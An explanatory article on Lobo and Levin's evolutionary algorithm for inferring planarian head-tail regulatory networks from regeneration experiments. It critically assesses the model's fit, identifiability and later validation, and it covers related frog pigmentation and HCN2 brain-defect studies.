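# Machine learning and models of regeneration at the Allen Discovery Center at Tufts

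## What problem did Lobo and Levin set their algorithm, and how did it work?

Planarians are freshwater flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a small fragment. Biologists have been cutting them up for more than a century, and more recently drugging them and switching off their genes, and recording what grew back. In 2015 Daniel Lobo and Michael Levin, then both at Tufts University in Massachusetts, used part of that record as data for a computer program. *Inferring Regulatory Networks from Experimental Morphological Phenotypes* (Lobo and Levin, 2015) describes the program, which searches for a regulatory network, a set of molecular products and the rules by which they activate or inhibit one another. The network has to make a simulated worm regrow the same body parts as real worms did after the same injuries and treatments.

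The algorithm predates the Allen Discovery Center at Tufts, which Levin directs. The Allen Institute's *The Paul G. Allen Frontiers Group announces Allen Discovery Center at Tufts*, dated 23 March 2016, put the center's funding at $10 million over four years, with a possible $20 million over eight. Tufts University's *A $10 Million Investment in the Life Sciences* gives a maximum of $30 million, which seems to include matching money from partners. The Allen Institute lists the center as active from 2016 to 2022, but pages on the center's own website, such as *Our Team*, still presented it as active in 2026. Lobo and Levin credit other funders for the algorithm, namely the US National Science Foundation, the National Institutes of Health, the US Army's medical research command and the Mathers Foundation.

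### The worm and its signals

A whole planarian can regrow from a piece about 1/279th the size of the original, a figure that Sánchez Alvarado (2026), in *What the planarian knows*, traces to Thomas Hunt Morgan's 1901 book *Regeneration*. Stem cells make up 20 to 30% of the worm's cells and can turn into any other type. After an amputation, they divide, gather at the wound and build new tissue, while some old cells die so that the remaining parts fit a smaller body. The worm is whole again within one or two weeks, according to *Modeling Planarian Regeneration* (Lobo, Beane and Levin, 2012), a review for engineers and computer scientists.

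A piece from the middle of the body has two wounds and grows a head at one and a tail at the other, in the same orientation as the original worm. Biologists call this head-tail polarity. Some of the genes involved are well known. Injury switches on *wnt1* at any wound, but switches on *notum*, which inhibits Wnt signals, mainly at wounds that face forward; *wnt1* then acts through *β-catenin* to suppress heads and promote tails, according to *Planarian microtubules form a network within muscle*. The core of the choice between head and tail was still unresolved in October 2025, when *egal-1 and microtubules promote regeneration polarity in planarians* appeared.

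Much of this knowledge comes from knock-downs, in which a researcher uses RNA interference (RNAi) to reduce one gene's activity and sees what changes. Knocking down *β-catenin*, for example, makes a head grow where the tail should be.

Cells also communicate electrically. Gap junctions are channels that let ions and small molecules pass directly between neighbouring cells, and every cell keeps a steady voltage across its membrane, called its resting potential. Both affect polarity. Lobo and colleagues list the standard results. A trunk fragment grows two heads in octanol, which blocks gap junctions, or in ivermectin, which depolarizes cells (brings their voltage closer to zero). In SCH-28080, which pushes the voltage the other way, the fragment grows no head. The change can outlast the drug. Quanta Magazine's *Does Behavior Emerge From Beyond the Physical World?* (2026) describes how Levin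 made two-headed worms in a chemical bath and then cut them up outside it. The pieces kept producing two-headed worms, generation after generation, until a different chemical reversed the effect.

### Why a diagram of genes does not give a shape

Geneticists usually summarize results like these in an arrow diagram, in which *β-catenin* promotes tail, *notum* inhibits *wnt1*, and so on. An arrow records that a part is necessary, since removing it spoiled the outcome. It doesn't show how strong the effect is, how fast the product breaks down, how far it spreads, or what happens in a cell where two arrows have opposite effects, and the shape depends on all of these. For example, two products that inhibit each other are drawn the same way whether the inhibition is weak or strong. If it is weak and gradual, both settle at an intermediate level in every cell. If it is strong and steep, one shuts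 the other off, and which one stays on depends on the cell's starting state.

Lobo and Levin wanted a constructive model, one specified fully enough that running it produces the body pattern. Running such a model forwards takes only computing time. Working back from an observed body to the rules that made it is an inverse problem, and much harder. To illustrate the difference, Levin wrote in *Computing the worm* (2015), a post on the developmental biology site The Node, that it is easy to iterate the function z² + c and get a fractal, but intractable to recover the formula behind an arbitrary pattern. Lobo's contribution to *A dynamic architecture of life* attributes this difficulty to feedback loops and nonlinear dynamics, which prevent any simple link between a rule and its effect. More data also makes the rules harder to find, because each new paper adds a result that the model must fit.

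With no analytical solution available, what remains is heuristic search, which means proposing a model, testing it and keeping it if it does better than the last. The approach had a track record. Researchers had used it to recover the network that patterns the early fruit fly embryo from one-dimensional measurements of gene expression, which *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration* counts among its most successful applications. Lobo and Levin's data were of a different kind. They had no measured gene levels to fit, only descriptions of which body parts a worm grew after somebody had cut or treated it. (Earlier mathematical models of planarians had dealt with surgery alone and tied none of their products to a particular gene.)

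### From published papers to a virtual worm

Lobo and Levin had to put the experiments into a formal language because a program cannot compare its output with photographs and prose. They used Planform, a tool built for the purpose. It stores a body as a graph of regions and the connections between them, along with the overall shape. For example, a normal worm is stored as a head, trunk and tail, and a two-headed worm as a head, trunk and head. Planform stores the experimental procedure as a nested set of basic operations, such as amputation, gene knockdown and drug treatment. The Lobo Lab, now at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, reports that the accompanying database contains more than 1,500 experiments. Its latest listed version dates from February 2018.

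Lobo and Levin gave the algorithm only a small selection of the experiments, from key papers on what determines whether a head or a tail regrows in two species. They made one dataset for each paper and another that combined them all. The encoding is two-dimensional, so it omits the difference between back and belly, and it also leaves out individual organs. The models are deterministic, so they cannot reproduce the results of a treatment that gives two heads in some worms and one head in others.

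Each simulated experiment then runs in two stages. The simulator first loads a normal worm. In the head region, it sets the "head" product to 1.0 and the "trunk" and "tail" products to zero, and it follows the same pattern for the trunk and tail regions. Signalling products start either at a uniform level across the body or in a pattern like that of one of the body regions. The patterned option matters because the region products cannot regulate anything else, so if every signal started at a uniform level, nothing in a fragment would clearly indicate which end had been the front. The simulator then runs the network's equations for a fixed time so that the worm can settle into a steady state.

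The experiment is then simulated. A cut moves the boundary of the body and sets every concentration outside it to zero, and a wound signal appears next to the cut. To represent octanol closing gap junctions, the simulation sets the diffusion constant of the affected product to zero. Lobo and Levin describe a knock-down slightly differently in two places, once as setting a production constant to zero and once as removing every activating link, but both are meant to stop the gene's product from being made. Real RNAi is often less complete. The equations run for another fixed time, and the final pattern of head, trunk and tail is the network's prediction.

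The simulator does not represent individual cells or membrane voltage. Jaume Baguñà, a planarian biologist, objected in a comment under Levin's post that the method jumps from gene networks to body shape and treats the cells in between as all alike. Levin agreed with the description but defended the approach as a simplifying first step, adding that later versions would represent cells and bioelectric signals. That is a reasonable defence of a first model, but the 2015 simulator cannot directly represent a drug like ivermectin, which acts by changing voltage, even though Levin's lab is best known for its work on bioelectricity.

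### The equation for one product

Every product in the network has its own equation, which gives the rate at which its concentration changes at each point in the body. Three things contribute: production, decay and diffusion. Lobo and Levin illustrate the form with a product *a* that has four regulators. Products *b* (an activator) and *c* (an inhibitor) are necessary, while *d* (an activator) and *e* (an inhibitor) are sufficient:

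$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial t}=\rho_a\min\left(\frac{b^{\eta_1}}{\alpha_1^{\eta_1}+b^{\eta_1}},\ \frac{\alpha_2^{\eta_2}}{\alpha_2^{\eta_2}+c^{\eta_2}},\ \max\left(\frac{d^{\eta_3}}{\alpha_3^{\eta_3}+d^{\eta_3}},\ \frac{\alpha_4^{\eta_4}}{\alpha_4^{\eta_4}+e^{\eta_4}}\right)\right)-\lambda_a a+D_a\nabla^2 a$$

The fractions are Hill functions, a standard way to describe how strongly one molecule affects another. Each turns a regulator's concentration into a number between 0 and 1. The dissociation constant α is the concentration at which the regulator has half its full effect, and the Hill coefficient η sets how sharply the effect increases with concentration. The production constant ρ then scales the combined result. The term λa removes the product in proportion to its concentration. The last term spreads the product to neighbouring points at a rate set by D, so a product stays in its cell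 if D is zero.

The min and max act as "and" and "or" respectively. Production can go no faster than the least favourable necessary regulator allows, because the model takes the minimum over those regulators. It takes the maximum over the sufficient ones, so the most favourable of them is enough, and this maximum is then included as one more entry in the minimum.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose a product has one necessary activator and one necessary inhibitor, both with a Hill coefficient of 2 and a dissociation constant of 0.5. If the activator's concentration is 0.5, its Hill function gives 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5. If the inhibitor's concentration is 0.25, its Hill function gives 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.0625) = 0.8. The minimum is 0.5, so with a production constant of 0.4 the product forms at a rate of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. With a decay constant of 0.2 and no diffusion,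 its concentration levels off at 1.0. Removing the inhibitor changes nothing, because the activator's value is still the minimum. If the activator is removed instead, the minimum falls to zero, so production stops and the existing product decays.

If both regulators are sufficient instead, the maximum is 0.8, and it stays at 0.8 when the activator is removed. Planarian regeneration shows this kind of redundancy. A trunk fragment regenerates normally after a knock-down of *wnt1* or *wnt11-5* alone, and grows two heads only when both are knocked down. That result would be hard to reproduce with a model that could combine regulators only with "and".

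Each product has four parameters (production, decay, diffusion and initial concentration) and each interaction has three (Hill coefficient, dissociation constant, and whether it is necessary or sufficient). The product *a* above and its four incoming links therefore need 16 values, and a hypothetical network of 10 products and 20 interactions would need 100. The search has to find all these values as well as which product acts on which.

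### What "zero error" means

To score a network, the program compares the simulated worm with the encoded real one, point by point. It compares only the head, trunk and tail products, not the levels of *β-catenin* or *wnt1*, so a network can get a perfect score with gene concentrations that no real worm has.

Planarians vary about tenfold in size depending on how well fed they are, so the program first centres both worms and scales them to match. For a point **a** in one and a point **b** in the other it then computes

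$$\lVert \mathbf a-\mathbf b\rVert_\varepsilon=\sum_{p\in P}\left(([p]_{\mathbf a}-[p]_{\mathbf b})^2-\varepsilon\right)_+$$

where [p] is the concentration of product *p*, *P* is the set of region products, and the small plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero. Lobo and Levin set the tolerance ε to 0.1. Since it applies to the squared difference, two concentrations can differ by up to about 0.32, the square root of 0.1, at no cost. A point where the head product stands at 0.7 instead of 1.0 is a perfect match. At 0.6 the squared difference is 0.16, and the excess of 0.06 goes into the score.

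There is also some slack in position. The program matches each point of worm *A*, on a grid *w* points wide and *h* points high, with the most similar point of worm *B* inside a radius *r* of 2, and averages the results:

$$d(A,B)=\frac{1}{w\cdot h}\sum_{i=1}^{w}\sum_{j=1}^{h}\log\left(1+\min_{\delta,\theta\in(-r,r)}\lVert \mathbf a_{i,j}-\mathbf b_{i+\delta,j+\theta}\rVert_\varepsilon\right)$$

A boundary between head and trunk that sits slightly too far back therefore carries no penalty. The logarithm keeps a few badly wrong points from outweighing the rest.

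The error of a network *M* on a set *E* of *n* experiments is the average of these distances plus a penalty for instability:

$$\text{error}(M,E)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(d(\Psi^{M}_{e_i},P_{e_i})+(\Delta^{M}_{e_i}-\mu)_+\right)$$

Here Ψ is the worm that the network produces in experiment *e*, and *P* with the same subscript is the worm that researchers observed. Δ measures how much the concentrations were still changing in the last time step. Lobo and Levin call it the maximum change in their text but the average change under the formula. The threshold μ is 0.0001. Without the penalty, a network could pass even if it only reached the right pattern momentarily at the end of the simulation. The program also adds an experiment with an unmanipulated worm, to rule out networks that can regrow heads but cannot maintain the shape of an uncut animal.

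Zero error means that the head, trunk and tail appear in the right places, within these tolerances, and stay there, both in every experiment and in the untouched worm. The score tests pattern strictly but chemistry only loosely, and it cannot distinguish between two different networks that both reach zero.

### The search

Levin calls the search module machine learning. It is an evolutionary algorithm and contains no neural network. The program breeds new candidate networks from a population of existing ones and keeps those that fit the experiments better. The starting candidates are simple networks of the three region products, the wound signal and whichever genes or drug targets the experiments perturbed, with random links and parameters. Most of them reproduce none of the experiments and cannot even maintain a normal worm.

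The algorithm makes new networks by crossover and mutation. Crossover combines two parents to make two offspring. If both parents have a given product, each offspring receives one parent's version at random. Products that only one parent has go to either offspring by chance. Each product keeps its incoming links, and if a link's regulator is missing from the new network, the program substitutes another. Lobo and Levin set crossover at 75%. Mutation then gives each parameter a 1% chance of changing to a random value, and each product and link a 1% chance of duplication and a 1.5% chance of deletion. In the hypothetical network with 100 parameters, about one value changes per offspring. Mutation can delete anything except the region products and the perturbed genes. A duplicated product gets new links, which is how unknown molecules not named in any experiment can enter a network.

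Deletion is more likely than duplication because selection by error alone does not keep networks small. A product with no path to head, trunk or tail does not affect the score, so selection does not remove it, whereas deleting a working part usually worsens the score and the offspring loses its place. At equal rates the networks would tend to grow, a problem known in evolutionary computation as bloat. The extra half a percent chance of deletion counteracts this. Some idle parts still survive for a while, and they can be useful, since a later mutation may connect one of them to a working part. Lobo and Levin did not tune these rates.

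They ran the search on 256 processor cores, with 32 subpopulations of 64 networks each, 2,048 in all. The subpopulations evolve separately, but every 250 generations on average, the program pairs them at random and shuffles the networks within each pair. This keeps one mediocre network from filling a subpopulation with its descendants and ending the exploration there. When a network reaches zero error, the program keeps looking for a smaller one that also has zero error, and stops once 250 generations pass without finding one.

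Baguñà's more basic complaint, beyond the missing cells, was that inverse problems have no solution unless someone supplies new prior knowledge. Levin answered that human scientists also try to infer models from existing data, and that it was too early to say a machine couldn't do it. Both have a point. Lobo and Levin gave the program no known gene interactions, so any it found came from the search. But they did specify the form of the equations, a wound signal at every cut and a list of genes that had to be present, and they chose to treat "head" as a single substance. Those choices narrow the problem enough to make a search possible, and a network that fits the data is a solution under those assumptions.

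Datasets of four knock-down experiments took an average of one hour, and those of eight took seven. A dataset of only three classical cuts took 21 hours. Lobo and Levin suggest it took longer because the data named no genes, so the program had to generate every signal from scratch. The combined set of 16 experiments took 42 hours to reach zero error.

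## What model did the algorithm find, and has it held up?

Lobo and Levin first ran the search on small sets of experiments, mostly one paper at a time. This gave six networks: four from gene knock-downs, one from the octanol experiments and one from classical cuts. The knock-downs covered seven genes, and these are some of the results the networks had to reproduce:

| Genes knocked down | What the cut worm regrew |
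|---|---|
| *β-catenin* | a head at both ends |
| *APC* | a tail at both ends |
| *wnt1* alone, or *wnt11-5* alone | a normal worm |
| *wnt1* and *wnt11-5* | a head at both ends |
| *hh* | no tail; the rear end stayed trunk |
| *wnt1* and *notum*, or *wnt1* and *hh* | no tail; the rear end stayed trunk |

The third and fourth rows come from the same dataset. In the network the search found for it, an unknown product switches on both *wnt1* and *wnt11-5*. Each promotes tail formation and inhibits head formation, so either is enough on its own. A biologist could have sketched this network by hand, but the program inferred it from body shapes alone and produced equations that can be simulated.

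The other networks also contain links that biologists already knew. In them, *β-catenin* suppresses heads and promotes tails, and both *APC* and *notum* inhibit *β-catenin*. Lobo and Levin listed another link, the inhibition of *wnt* by *notum*, among regulations discovered only recently, in other animals. A 2016 review from the lab, *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration*, called it a prediction that later experiments had confirmed. But planarian biologists knew about it before the algorithm was published. *Expression in Planarian Neoblasts after Injury Controls Anterior Pole Regeneration*, from 2014, cites earlier evidence that *notum* can inhibit Wnt signalling in planarians, as well as in fruit flies and zebrafish. Recovering this known link is good evidence that the method works.

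### The combined network

The search on the pooled data ended with a network that reproduces all 16 outcomes. Lobo and Levin write that it "correctly predicts" them, but "reproduces" is more accurate because the search used all 16 to select the network.

Besides head, trunk, tail and the wound signal, the network has ten products. Seven are the known genes from the knock-downs: *β-catenin*, *APC*, *notum*, *wnt1*, *wnt11-5*, *hh* and *ptc*. The eighth is an unidentified substance that spreads through gap junctions. The program had to keep these eight because the experiments perturbed them, so the search only had to find their connections and parameters. The last two are unknown regulators, labelled *a* and *b*, that the program added itself.

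That may be why both Levin's post on The Node and the university's press release, Tufts Now's *Planarian Regeneration Model Discovered by Artificial Intelligence* (2015), mention "only two unknowns". Strictly there are three, since nobody had identified the gap-junction substance either. The search used only 16 experiments from the database, but the press release describes the database as comprising most of the known experimental literature on head versus tail regeneration, which could lead readers to think the network explains most of that literature.

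Lobo and Levin then tried to identify *a* and *b* by searching public databases of molecular interactions for molecules with the same neighbours. For *b*, they searched human data and found one molecule, *hnf4*, that interacts with both of its neighbours, *β-catenin* and *hh*. Planarians have a version of this gene. For *a*, the best match was the Frizzled family of receptors, which interact with *β-catenin*, *wnt1* and *wnt11*. No one had reported an effect from knocking down any single Frizzled gene in planarians, so Lobo and Levin suggested that several of them do the same job and that *a* stands for the group.

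These matches are reasonable guesses, but an interaction between two human molecules is weak evidence that one regulates the other in a flatworm. Levin wrote in an October 2015 post that the two unknowns "have since been identified". The lab's April 2016 review makes a weaker claim, describing the Frizzled match as pending validation.

Levin was pleased that the network was small and easy to understand, not a "hairball". Lobo and Levin were also surprised that their networks were about as complex as the ones human scientists draw. The networks are small partly because the search favours small ones. Their size makes the model easier to test, but it doesn't show that the worm's own regulation is simple.

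### Three networks, one dataset

Lobo and Levin repeated the search on the same 16 experiments and ended up with three different networks, all with zero error. They presented the smallest as their main result. The three share 14 interactions, which Lobo and Levin consider the most important for explaining the data.

A rough parameter count shows why the searches could find different networks. The ten regulators have four parameters each, for a total of 40. The 14 shared interactions, all of which are in the published network, have three each, for another 42. The published network therefore has at least 82 parameters, not counting those for the head, trunk and tail products, the wound signal or any interaction that the other two networks lack. Fourteen of the 82 are either-or choices (necessary or sufficient), and the rest are continuous numbers.

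These compare with 16 outcomes and the uncut worm. Each outcome is more than one data point, because the simulated worm has to match the real one across its whole body and stay that way. But the pattern shows little beyond which regions form, in what order and roughly where, and several experiments end in the same pattern, such as two heads.

Some of the parameters could not be determined even with unlimited data of this kind. Take a regulator *b* that starts at a uniform level, and halve both its production constant and its starting concentration. Decay and diffusion are proportional to concentration, so there is now half as much *b* everywhere and at every moment. Then also halve the dissociation constant α on every link by which *b* regulates something. The Hill function gives the same value as before:

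$$\frac{(b/2)^{\eta}}{(\alpha/2)^{\eta}+(b/2)^{\eta}}=\frac{b^{\eta}}{\alpha^{\eta}+b^{\eta}}$$

Every other product, and the worm itself, behaves exactly as it did before the rescaling, after any cut, knock-down or drug in the simulator. Each regulator that starts at a uniform level can be rescaled separately with the same result. Only a measurement of the regulator itself could determine its scale, and the dataset contains no such measurements.

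So I would not treat the fitted numbers, such as the rate at which *wnt1* breaks down, as facts about planarians. The links are better supported, especially the 14 that recur, but I would be wary of taking recurrence as proof. All three searches used the same form of equation, the same compulsory genes and the same bias towards small networks, so a link might recur because this kind of search finds it easily. The three successful searches also found three different networks, so there are probably many more.

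If two networks fit all the existing data but predict different results for an experiment nobody has done, running that experiment can rule one of them out. Lobo and Levin suggest using the method this way, to propose new perturbations to test in the lab.

Lobo and Levin also ran a held-out test. They removed three experiments from the combined set, ran the search on the remaining 13, and used the resulting network to simulate the missing three. It predicted all three outcomes correctly. This is better evidence than a perfect fit, because a network that had only memorised its data could get them right only by chance. But the test was small. Lobo and Levin report only one of the 560 ways to leave three experiments out of 16. Only a handful of outcomes are possible, so a lucky guess is possible too. With four equally likely outcomes, guessing would get all three right about once in 64 attempts.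 The test also used a new network, fitted to 13 experiments, so its success supports the method more than it supports the published network.

### The *hnf4* experiment

A year later, Lobo, Morokuma and Levin (2016) put the model to a harder test in *Computational discovery and in vivo validation of hnf4 as a regulatory gene*. Knocking down *hh* leaves a trunk fragment without a tail, and the published model predicted that knocking down *hnf4* as well would bring the tail back. They simulated single and multiple knock-downs of *hnf4*, *hh* and *β-catenin*, then did the same experiments on living worms. They report that the worms regrew as predicted, including the rescued tail.

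This is stronger evidence than the held-out test, because nobody knew the answer when the search ran. The prediction is also surprising, since one might expect a worm missing two regulators to do worse than a worm missing one. If the tail does return, *hnf4* presumably works against tail formation, at least when *hh* is low. The result supports both the network and the guess that *b* is *hnf4*. It would not help to choose between the three networks of 2015 if the other two also predict the rescue.

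Jaume Baguñà was not convinced. His first comment under Levin's post had asked how many interesting new discoveries the work had produced, besides raising the objections about inverse problems and missing cells. Levin replied that the model was less than a year old, that his lab had already confirmed some of its new predictions in worms, and that other planarian labs were welcome to test it too. He added that he was not claiming to have found "the correct" model. Baguñà came back in May 2016, after the *hnf4* paper had appeared, with three more points:

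- *hnf4* is a key gene for the gut, so knocking it down should badly distort the middle of the body. Why did these worms look normal?
- He saw little difference in tail area between the *hnf4* and *hh* worms. The *hnf4* worms had a larger blastema (the bud of new tissue at a wound), which he thought probably accounted for the statistical significance.
- He wanted to see the same experiments on head and tail fragments, and considered this the most important point.

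He later posted a reminder that he had received no answer, and no reply from Levin follows it on The Node.

Later work supports the premise of the first point. *The BAF chromatin remodeling complex licenses planarian stem cells access* groups *hnf4* with the genes that control the gut lineage and uses it to mark the stem cells associated with that lineage. One possible answer is that the model contains no organs, so a worm with a damaged gut counts as normal if its head, trunk and tail are in the right places. Knock-downs are also often incomplete. But neither fact explains why Baguñà saw no distortion in the real animals, and a gene that affects the gut might change the size of a regrowing tail without any role in polarity.

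The second point is about measurement, and a repeat by another lab could settle it. The third would extend the test. A trunk fragment has to regrow both ends, but a head fragment only has to regrow the rear, so using head fragments would show whether *hnf4* affects the tail when no new head is forming. No group outside the original collaboration appears to have repeated the experiment or tested the network's other predictions in worms. Judging by titles, neither lab's publication list includes a test of the Frizzled match. One obvious test would be to knock down several Frizzled genes together, since the hypothesis is that they compensate for each other's loss.

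### Older equations and later models

When a planarian is cut, the cells just in front of the cut make a tail and the cells just behind it make a head, even though they had been neighbours with almost the same position in the body. Any model of planarian polarity has to explain this difference. *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration* points out that a simple gradient of some substance along the body does not.

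According to the review, Jonathan Slack gave the first mechanistic answer. His theory divides the worm into territories with ordered codes. After a cut, stem cells compare their own territory's code with the code at the wound. If the wound's code is higher, the new tissue takes the highest possible code, and otherwise the lowest. The worm then fills in whatever belongs in between. The theory specifies every step, but it conflicts with Morgan's earlier observation that a new pharynx can form in old tissue as well as new.

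Hans Meinhardt developed a different kind of model, partly with Alfred Gierer. In it, one substance promotes its own production locally, while an inhibitor spreads further and suppresses that production elsewhere. Together the two substances can create a pattern from an almost uniform state, and the model accounts for how a cut worm keeps its polarity and regains its proportions. Werner and colleagues later added a third diffusing molecule so that the pattern scales with the length of the worm.

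The 2015 network has one large advantage over these models, which is that its genes are named, so a biologist can knock one down in the simulator and in the animal and compare the results. Meinhardt's planarian models covered only surgical experiments, but they offer an explanation of how a pattern can arise at all. Lobo and Levin's simulator starts with a complete worm, and its signals may already be patterned too, so their network has to preserve and repair a head-tail axis but not create one from nothing.

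Biologists have since found many more components. Scimone et al. (2016) identified 44 genes that are active in particular regions of planarian muscle, and two circuits of Wnt and FGFRL genes that control position along the body. Lander and Petersen (2016), in *Wnt, Ptk7, and FGFRL expression gradients control trunk positional identity*, showed that gradients of such genes determine position within the trunk, whereas the 2015 network represents the trunk as a single product. The network's named components do not include Ptk7 or FGFRL, or the *egal-1* and microtubules that biologists were linking to polarity in 2025. The network could still be right about the links it has, but it is at best a small part of the mechanism.

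Besides the missing organs and third dimension, Lobo and Levin acknowledged that the model leaves out cell movement, division and death. They thought randomness would be easy to add to the equations but would take a lot of computation, because the program would have to simulate each experiment many times to find how often each outcome occurs.

Levin's lab later modeled some of what was missing, mostly with different kinds of model. Tufts University's *Planaria*, a list of the lab's papers on the worm, includes a 2019 paper by Pietak and colleagues on neural control of the body axis and a 2020 model by Cervera and colleagues that bases head-tail patterning on ion channels and gap junctions. In 2022 Grodstein and Levin published a computational account of the random but lasting changes in polarity that bioelectric treatments cause, which a deterministic network cannot reproduce. These models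 address the voltage effects that the 2015 simulator could not represent. The lab now has several partial explanations of the same head-tail decision, but no single model that combines them with the 2015 gene network.

Lobo's group in Maryland has kept working on both planarians and automated inference. Lobo Lab's *Publications* lists a 2019 model of how planarians divide in two to reproduce, based on Turing patterns, the family of mechanisms that includes Meinhardt's equations. In 2021 the group published a version of the evolutionary search that runs on multiple graphics processors. In 2024 it published a model of how a planarian's shape changes as it grows and shrinks, and a method for automatically designing pattern-forming gene networks. A 2025 paper deals with feedback between signalling molecules and tissue growth. In his 2015 post, Levin said the system's power was that researchers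 could keep adding new papers to the database and rerun the inference to find better models. Ten years later, neither lab's list has a title announcing an updated head-tail network.

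## Has the lab used AI to find bioelectric interventions?

The clearest case is a study of pigment cells in frog tadpoles, for which Levin's lab adapted the evolutionary search it had built for planarians. The study led to a new combination of three treatments, which had an effect nobody had seen before, but none of the three directly changes a cell's voltage. In their work on voltage and electric fields, the lab and its partners have mostly either used physical simulation or used an algorithm to set the strength of a treatment that people had already chosen.

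### One coin for the whole tadpole

In embryos of the frog *Xenopus laevis*, a sparse population of cells carries a particular chloride channel. Ivermectin locks this channel open, which lets chloride out and depolarizes the cells. When Levin's lab tried this, it first noticed a change in other cells, the melanocytes, or pigment cells. They multiplied, grew long branches and invaded the brain and blood vessels, and the tadpoles turned black. The result looks like spreading melanoma, but it needs no mutation or carcinogen. The lab's own account, The Node's *AI tackles variability of metastatic conversion triggered by bioelectric disregulation* (2015), calls the depolarized cells "instructor" cells because they change the behaviour of cells far away.

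Each tadpole either converted completely or stayed normal. About 98% converted after ivermectin and 1% with no treatment, and other drugs each had a characteristic rate in between. In Tufts University's *Artificial Intelligence Uncovers Clues to Why Embryos Develop Abnormally* (2015), Levin compared all the pigment cells in a tadpole to a single coin that lands heads or tails.

The lab already had an arrow diagram of the pathway. Depolarization affects a serotonin transporter, and the signal then passes through serotonin receptors and other molecules inside the cell. But the diagram could not predict what percentage of tadpoles a given drug would convert. In 2015 Maria Lobikin, Lobo, Levin and colleagues used the evolutionary search to find a network that could. Lobikin first identified the receptors, hormones and signalling proteins involved, and the search then determined how they connect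 and how strongly. The team fitted the network to 20 experiments that used at most two reagents each, then validated it on seven more that used two or three.

The model has 14 equations of the same general kind as the planarian ones, plus random noise. Because of the noise, two simulated embryos with the same starting point and drugs can settle into different stable states, called attractors. The search also found that two different molecular states lead to the same black tadpole, which the lab had not suspected.

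The model describes an embryo's pigmentation with a single number, from 0 for normal to 1 for complete conversion, and contains no separate cells. It can therefore explain why 98% of tadpoles convert after one treatment and far fewer after another, but not why all the cells in a tadpole have the same outcome, because that uniformity is built into the model.

### Searching 576 combinations

In *Discovering novel phenotypes with automatically inferred dynamic models*, Lobo, Lobikin and Levin (2017) used the model to look for a result the lab had never observed, a tadpole in which only some of the pigment cells convert. They simulated all 576 combinations of up to three reagents from a list of 15, including no reagents at all, and ran each one 100 times, for a total of 57,600 simulations. Machine learning had produced the model, but this step only enumerated the combinations.

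They scored each combination by how far its simulated embryos ended, on average, from the nearer extreme (normal or fully converted), and looked for scores above 0.1. Only one combination passed:

- altanserin, which blocks a serotonin receptor;
- reserpine, which blocks VMAT, a transporter that packs serotonin into storage compartments inside cells;
- mRNA for a permanently active form of CREB, a protein that switches other genes on.

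In the model, this mixture creates a new attractor at a conversion level of 0.25. The lab then gave the mixture to real embryos:

| | Normal | Partly converted | Fully converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model (100 runs) | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| Tadpoles (167) | 24% | 22% | 54% |

Of the 313 embryos treated with ivermectin, 97% converted, while 99% of the 258 control embryos were normal. The partly converted tadpoles had invading pigment cells in some areas and normal ones in others. One had invading cells around its right eye and normal cells around its left. About 10% of the partly converted animals also developed nodules, which the lab had not seen in any earlier experiment.

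The new phenotype appeared, and the model correctly predicted how many animals would stay normal. It was wrong about the rest, most of which converted fully. Lobo and colleagues suggest that full conversion may be temporary. In several simulations that ended in partial conversion, the embryo first passed through a high level of conversion, and the model has no realistic timing because the training data contained none. This is possible, but about 70% of the affected tadpoles would have to have been observed during that temporary stage. Testing this would require keeping the tadpoles alive longer, which the lab had not managed to do.

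A simpler explanation for the patchwork would be that the CREB mRNA reached only some of the cells, since the lab injected it into one cell of a 32-cell embryo. Lobo and colleagues reject this because the same injection on its own converts about 45% of animals completely and none partially. This is a good argument that mRNA distribution is not the whole cause. But the match with the model is looser than it sounds. The model does not represent cells, so a value of 0.25 could equally mean a tadpole that is slightly dark all over.

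The scoring rule may also have caused the search to miss treatments that partly convert a minority of animals. In the model, fully converted embryos settle at 0.92, so each counts as 0.08 in the average, while a partly converted one counts as 0.25. The predicted outcome scores 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19. If the real tadpoles had the same conversion levels, the real outcome would score 0.22 × 0.25 + 0.54 × 0.08, or about 0.098, which is just under the cut-off. The search would then have missed the treatment if the model had predicted the right frequencies.

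In Tufts University's *Artificial intelligence uncovers new insight into biophysics of cancer* (2017), Levin said that the lab would "never have come up with" the treatment on its own. That is easy to believe, because 455 of the 576 combinations contain three reagents, and the 27 experiments used to build the model tested at most seven of those. Testing every combination in animals would have taken a huge number of embryos, whereas, as Lobo told UMBC, his university, "You can do a lot of cheap experiments inside a computer." Because so few three-reagent combinations had been tested, nobody knows how rare partial conversion is. The 2017 experiment compared the chosen mixture only with untreated embryos and ivermectin. It would have been useful to also test a few mixtures that the model predicted would fail.

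This counts as a bioelectric intervention only under a loose definition. A voltage change can start the conversion, but the three reagents act on later steps in the pathway, serotonin signalling and CREB, and the embryos that received them had not been depolarized with ivermectin. The treatment is also not a therapy, since it made about three quarters of otherwise healthy embryos abnormal.

### Rescuing the frog brain with HCN2

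A second frog study did change voltage, using a physical simulation but no machine learning. In *HCN2 Rescues brain defects by enforcing endogenous voltage pre-patterns*, Pai, Pietak and colleagues (2018) studied how nicotine damages the developing brain. They used BETSE, a program that calculates voltages across a tissue from its ion concentrations, channels and pumps. In the simulated embryo, cells of the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, rest at about −50 millivolts and the tissue around them at about −5. The brain needs this contrast to form properly. Simulated nicotine weakened it by depolarizing the neural tube, and measurements in real embryos confirmed a shift of about 15 millivolts.

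Pai and colleagues needed to make the neural tube more negative while keeping the surrounding tissue near zero, so they simulated an idealized channel that opens only in cells that are already strongly negative and makes them more so. HCN2, a channel found mainly in the heart and nervous system, behaves this way in the model. It brought the simulated neural tube to about −80 millivolts without affecting neighbouring cells, even though every cell had the channel. Pai and colleagues write that the model identified HCN2, but a simulator of this kind only calculates the effects of the channels it is given. People chose the candidates and used the simulator to find out which would work and why.

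About 60% of tadpoles exposed to nicotine alone had major brain defects, compared with 7% of untreated tadpoles and 6% of those given both nicotine and HCN2 mRNA. A disabled version of the channel gave no protection (about 70% had defects). Pai and colleagues also used shocks to train tadpoles to avoid red light. All 25 controls learned, but only about 12% of 26 nicotine-exposed animals did, even though the test used only animals that looked normal. Of 20 exposed animals given HCN2, 85% learned. The simulation predicted the direction of the voltage change more accurately than its size. In embryos without nicotine, HCN2 shifted the voltage by about 15 millivolts, not the predicted 30.

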